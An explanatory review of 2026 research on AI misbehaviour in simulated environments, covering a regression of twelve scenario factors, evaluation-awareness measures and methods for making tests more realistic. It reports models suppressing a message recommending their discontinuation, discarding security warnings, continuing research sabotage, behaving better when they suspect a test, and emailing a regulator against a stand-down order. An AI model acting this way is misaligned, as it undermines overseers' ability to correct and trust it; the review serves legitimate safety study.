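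*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) measures how much each part of a scenario affects a model's behaviour, using 11 simulated environments built at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI systems. Each environment gives a model a chance to do something people would disapprove of, without telling it to. The paper calls such acts unsanctioned behaviour. In one environment, the model can fail to send an email about chips. In another, it picks out important Slack messages for a chief executive and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the model. In a third, it filters spam and can wrongly discard a warning about an AI security incident.

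The researchers randomized 12 factors independently and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The models range from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so newer ones remain untested. A judge model looked for one specific act in each environment.

They then fitted a logistic regression:

ln(odds of unsanctioned behaviour) = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂

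Here b is the baseline for one model in one environment, and each c is the effect of one factor's current setting. As in Kutomanov's word-replacement test, the regression uses odds, and a 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. The odds ratio is the number that multiplies the odds. An odds ratio of 2 changes odds of 1 to 9 into 2 to 9, which raises the probability from 10% to 2/11, or about 18%. The same odds ratio would raise a 50% chance to about 67%.

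Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds ratios to differences in percentage points because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger relative change than one from 50% to 54%. The regression assumes that the effects of different factors add up on the log-odds scale, which means their odds ratios multiply. For example, two factors with odds ratios of 1.5 would together multiply the odds by 2.25, raising a 10% chance to 20%. An exploratory check of a few combinations found no significant exceptions to this assumption.

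The regression is Bayesian, which means that it starts with a broad range of possible effects and narrows the range as data come in.

### Instructions compared with surroundings

UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* estimates that a stated goal and a conflict over goals each have an effect of roughly 1.5, depending on how capable the models are. The table describes all 12 effects.

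| Factor | What changed | Effect on unsanctioned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | Whether the system prompt gives the model a goal | Odds ratio of roughly 1.5 |
| Goal conflict | Whether the surrounding messages show people with different aims | Odds ratio of roughly 1.5, larger for recent Claude models |
| Threat | Whether an AI faces replacement or restriction | An increase on average, but less consistent |
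| Oversight | Whether a person will review the model's actions | Inconsistent and seldom large |
| Efficacy | Whether the act would achieve anything | Small |
| Privacy of reasoning | Who can supposedly read the model's reasoning | Less consistent than the effect of goals |
| Instruction against misalignment | Whether the prompt discourages unwanted acts | Among the largest |
| Instruction on independence | Whether to act alone or consult people | Among the largest |
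| Instruction on reasoning | How to think about the task | Smaller than the four largest |
| Unrelated content | How much irrelevant material surrounds the task | Up for Anthropic's models, down for Meta's, near zero for Google's |
| Date | When the scenario takes place | No consistent direction |
| Reasoning tag | The name of the tag for written reasoning | Very small |

Three of the four largest effects come from explicit instructions to pursue a goal, to avoid unwanted acts, and to either act alone or consult people. The fourth, goal conflict, comes from the surroundings. Instructions therefore strongly influence this behaviour, but a model with the same instructions can still act differently when the messages from its colleagues change.

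This comparison partly reflects how strong the cues were. Goal conflicts often took up several paragraphs, while the evidence that an act would achieve nothing could be a single calendar entry, which some models may have missed.

The study groups the factors differently. It calls the first six in the table strategic, because they would matter to an agent that worked out how best to achieve its goals, and the other six non-strategic. To compare the groups, the researchers measured how much each improved the regression's fit. For example, the strategic factors alone might improve the fit by 40 units, the others alone by 30, and all 12 together by 60. Adding the strategic factors would then gain 40 units if they went in first and 30 if they went in second. Their share would be the average, 35, divided by 60, or about 58%.

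The actual share was slightly over half, and for most models it was between 30% and 70%. There was too little evidence to estimate it for six of the 23 models. UK AISI acknowledges that this share depends on what the researchers chose to vary, which is also true of the variance shares for prompts and models.

Even with every factor included, the regression leaves much of the variation unexplained. In a sample of models and environments, a version that also used scenario-specific details explained about half of the variation that was predictable in principle. Changing the threshold for reporting an incident or writing an alert in a more theatrical style had a large effect, while small changes in the wording of the user's request had almost none.

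### Whether the models were pursuing goals

Stated goals and goal conflicts increased unsanctioned behaviour, as expected, in 92% of the cases where they had a clear effect. According to UK AISI, the overall results support the view that earlier examples of misconduct were partly genuine misalignment, in which a model acts on aims that differ from people's.

The evidence for that is weaker than the 92% suggests. Much of the effect of goal conflict came from the chip email. The Claude 4.5 models almost always sent it when there was no conflict, but when there was, they often asked the manager for clarification first. That counts as unsanctioned because the decision was urgent, but a careful human assistant might do the same. When Järviniemi and colleagues repeated the analysis without the four most ambiguous environments, the effects of goals became much smaller for the more capable half of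 the models.

Whether suppressing the message would work had only a small effect on the models' behaviour, which also counts against the idea that they were calculating consequences. An agent trying to protect itself should have less reason to suppress a message when doing so would achieve nothing.

*Propensity Inference* does not settle why the models acted as they did. *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, a post by a member of the team, distinguishes showing that safety training sometimes fails from showing that it fails because models reason strategically about their goals. It argues that supporting the second claim requires explicit models of how an AI makes decisions, tested by how well they predict behaviour in new environments.

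The rates are weak evidence of how often models misbehave in ordinary use. The first versions of the environments typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so the researchers revised them until some appeared. Even then, GPT-5 misbehaved in only one of the 11. Revising a test this way can also create false effects. If researchers keep rewriting a scenario that contains a threat until a model misbehaves, removing the threat will probably reduce misbehaviour even if the threat had nothing to do with it, because they tuned everything else with the threat in place. To limit this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tried their revisions on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models.

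### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Some of these models suspected that the workplaces weren't real. Claude Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 30% of the transcripts the researchers scanned, ranging from 2% to 69% depending on the environment.

An unprompted measure counts how often a model mentions the possibility of a test without being asked, while a prompted measure asks it directly. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used both on simulated research jobs at an AI company, where a model could sabotage safety work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it. A pre-release version of Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1% of cases, respectively.

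Their prompted measures took two forms. In one, the model read two transcripts and chose the one more likely to come from a test, so random guessing would be right half the time. In the other, the researchers put a single transcript into the model's context and then asked whether it had been a test.

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) treat the rate at which models mention a test unprompted as a lower bound on awareness, because a model may recognise a test and not mention it. They consider the prompted measure closer to an upper bound, since a model that can identify a test when asked might not have thought about it otherwise.

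### Awareness from the task and from the environment

Either the task or the appearance of the simulated environment may lead a model to treat its situation as a test. Souly and colleagues call these task-driven and environment-driven awareness. A request to weaken a safety monitor could look like a test even in a real workplace, and an implausible file listing could reveal that even a routine coding task is simulated.

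The researchers separated the two using records of their own institute's use of Claude Code. They summarised the real jobs and reran them in a simulation. Because the real and simulated jobs involved the same kinds of task, any remaining difference had to come from the environment or from the model doing the work.

The simulation used Petri, a tool in which one model plays the user and invents the results of the tested model's tool calls. Souly and colleagues added a system prompt and tools modelled on Claude Code. When models compared the resulting transcripts of ordinary coding tasks with real ones, most did worse than chance at telling them apart, and the best was right 62% of the time.

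In the sabotage scenarios, the models still identified the simulated transcripts as tests. Souly and colleagues argue that this may be unavoidable, but not always harmful to the evaluation. If a company gave a model the same task in deployment, the task would look just as suspicious, and the model might behave as it did in the test. This argument depends on such tasks coming up in deployment, and many of the risky ones probably don't yet.

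The cues also vary with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) examines the reasons six small open models gave for judging a prompt to be a test or a real request. In models with under 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the reasons concerned format or artificial details, such as multiple-choice options and made-up names. In models with about 12 to 14 billion, that share fell to about 60%, while inferences about the prompt's purpose and recall of known benchmarks made up about 35%. These stated reasons may not be what led the models to their judgements.

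When such cues were edited out of 200 prompts that models had confidently labelled as tests, the models changed their label 48% of the time on average. Shifting the models' activations as well raised this to about 70%. A tester can therefore remove many obvious signs, at least for small models, but the models still labelled some of the prompts as tests.

### Telling a model that it is deployed

Language models may still answer that they are being tested when the system prompt says the conversation is real. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026), several open models received such a prompt and then had to answer whether they were in a test or talking to a real user. The probability of answering "test" was between 15% and 55%, depending on the model and the text that followed the prompt. With no system prompt, it was about as high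 or higher.

Each request contained a programming question and a passage GPT-5 had written to imitate either AI researchers, with technical vocabulary, long sentences and citations, or ordinary users. The researcher style raised the probability of answering "test" by 13 to 27 percentage points for every model and system prompt tried. This signal was implicit, because the passage contained no statement that a researcher had written it.

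Under the deployment prompt, the reasoning versions of three models detected a test more often than the ordinary versions, by 9.3 to 30.8 percentage points. Their reasoning referred to signs such as "textbook comprehensiveness", which the ordinary versions tended to treat as natural.

The exact probabilities probably don't carry over to real products. Asking about testing may itself have made the models more likely to answer "test", which was the correct answer. The researchers also paired the passages with programming questions at random, which could make even the ordinary style look artificial. These problems affect both styles, so they are less likely to explain the difference between the two.

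A system prompt can tell a model how to act, but any claim it makes about the world is just one of many pieces of evidence in the context. The claim "You are deployed" is especially weak evidence because a tester can write it as easily as a real developer. If a model starts with even odds that it is in a test, and the sentence appears equally often in tests and real products, reading it should leave the odds at 1 to 1. A developer therefore can't rely on an instruction to control what a model infers about its situation, or any behaviour that depends on that inference.

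### Recognising a test and acting differently

UK AISI defines evaluation awareness as recognising a test and changing behaviour as a result. Most of the measurements above cover only recognition, which may not change behaviour. A model might remark that a scenario looks artificial and then do what it would have done anyway.

Comparing runs with and without such remarks isn't enough to show whether suspicion changes behaviour, because a crude scenario might make a model both more suspicious and more careful even if the suspicion had no effect. Järviniemi and colleagues considered estimating the effect of awareness after accounting for their 12 factors, but their data did not provide strong evidence either way. They found that the SCRATCHPAD_REASONING tag had a small effect on their most capable group of models. Published safety tests often use that tag, so models may have learned to act a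 little differently when they see it.

Better evidence comes from experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested while keeping the scenario the same. Baek and colleagues describe two such experiments from 2025. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, found that models often referred to the test in their reasoning, and that interventions to remove this awareness reliably increased misbehaviour. Anthropic suppressed activations associated with test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown almost no misalignment in its evaluations, and misbehaviour also increased. Suppressing activations can affect more than test awareness, but two different methods gave similar results, so it is likely that some models behave better because they recognise a test.

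Awareness of being tested could also make a model behave worse. Baek and colleagues suggest that some models misbehave in tests to give safety researchers the interesting result they seem to want. They trained four models to be more sycophantic, and three became significantly better at telling the researcher style from the ordinary one. But the training barely increased misaligned behaviour on other tests. The experiment links sycophancy to noticing signs of a test but does not show that either causes misconduct, and Baek and colleagues say that strategic deception remains possible.

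A model can do well on a safety test because it wouldn't misbehave or because it recognised the test. In later evaluations, UK AISI checked whether models would continue an attempt to sabotage research. Claude Mythos Preview actively did so 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. The institute advises caution about these results, partly because evaluation awareness is increasing.

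### How close simulations come to real use

Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to make Petri's simulations more realistic for newer models. Their first method, critique refinement, uses a copy of the tested model as a critic. Before each step, the simulator drafts four actions. The critic explains what makes each one look artificial, and the simulator revises it. After two rounds, the critic picks the most realistic of the four. The second method, for coding tasks, runs the tested model inside a real product harness such as Claude Code, which supplies its own system prompt, tool descriptions and reminders.

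To score realism, the tested model compared each simulated transcript with one from real use. The table shows how often it judged the simulated one more realistic. If it couldn't tell them apart, the figure would be about 50%.

| Model | Standard | Critique refinement | Standard, coding | Product harness, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
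| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Critique refinement closed about 40% of the gap to 50% for Sonnet 4.6, 25% for Gemini, and 10% for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The product harness closed about 29% for Sonnet and no more than 6% for the others. On coding tasks, combining the two methods worked better than either alone for every model, but the simulations were still easy to distinguish from real use.

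These results look much worse than the near-chance accuracy that Souly and colleagues reported. The models are newer, but the tasks also differ. Souly and colleagues got their best result with ordinary tasks from real use, while Ahlqvist and colleagues simulated scenarios designed to provoke misconduct, where the requests are unusual even if the harness is realistic.

Making scenarios more realistic also tended to move them away from what the test was meant to examine. This was worst for GPT-5.5, whose critiques mentioned the test's purpose only about 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. The scenarios that stayed on topic still became more realistic.

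The refined, more realistic tests changed which misconduct appeared. In the standard versions, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, after it had found evidence of wrongdoing, received a blunt order to stand down and had no person to turn to. The refined versions never combined those conditions, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns internally instead. Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, refused openly harmful requests in the standard versions but went along with similar harm in the refined ones, where it came up gradually within routine work. It often did so after noting the problem in its reasoning. Because the refined requests were subtler as well as more lifelike, the experiment can't show how much of the change came from weaker suspicion of being tested and how much from the different requests.
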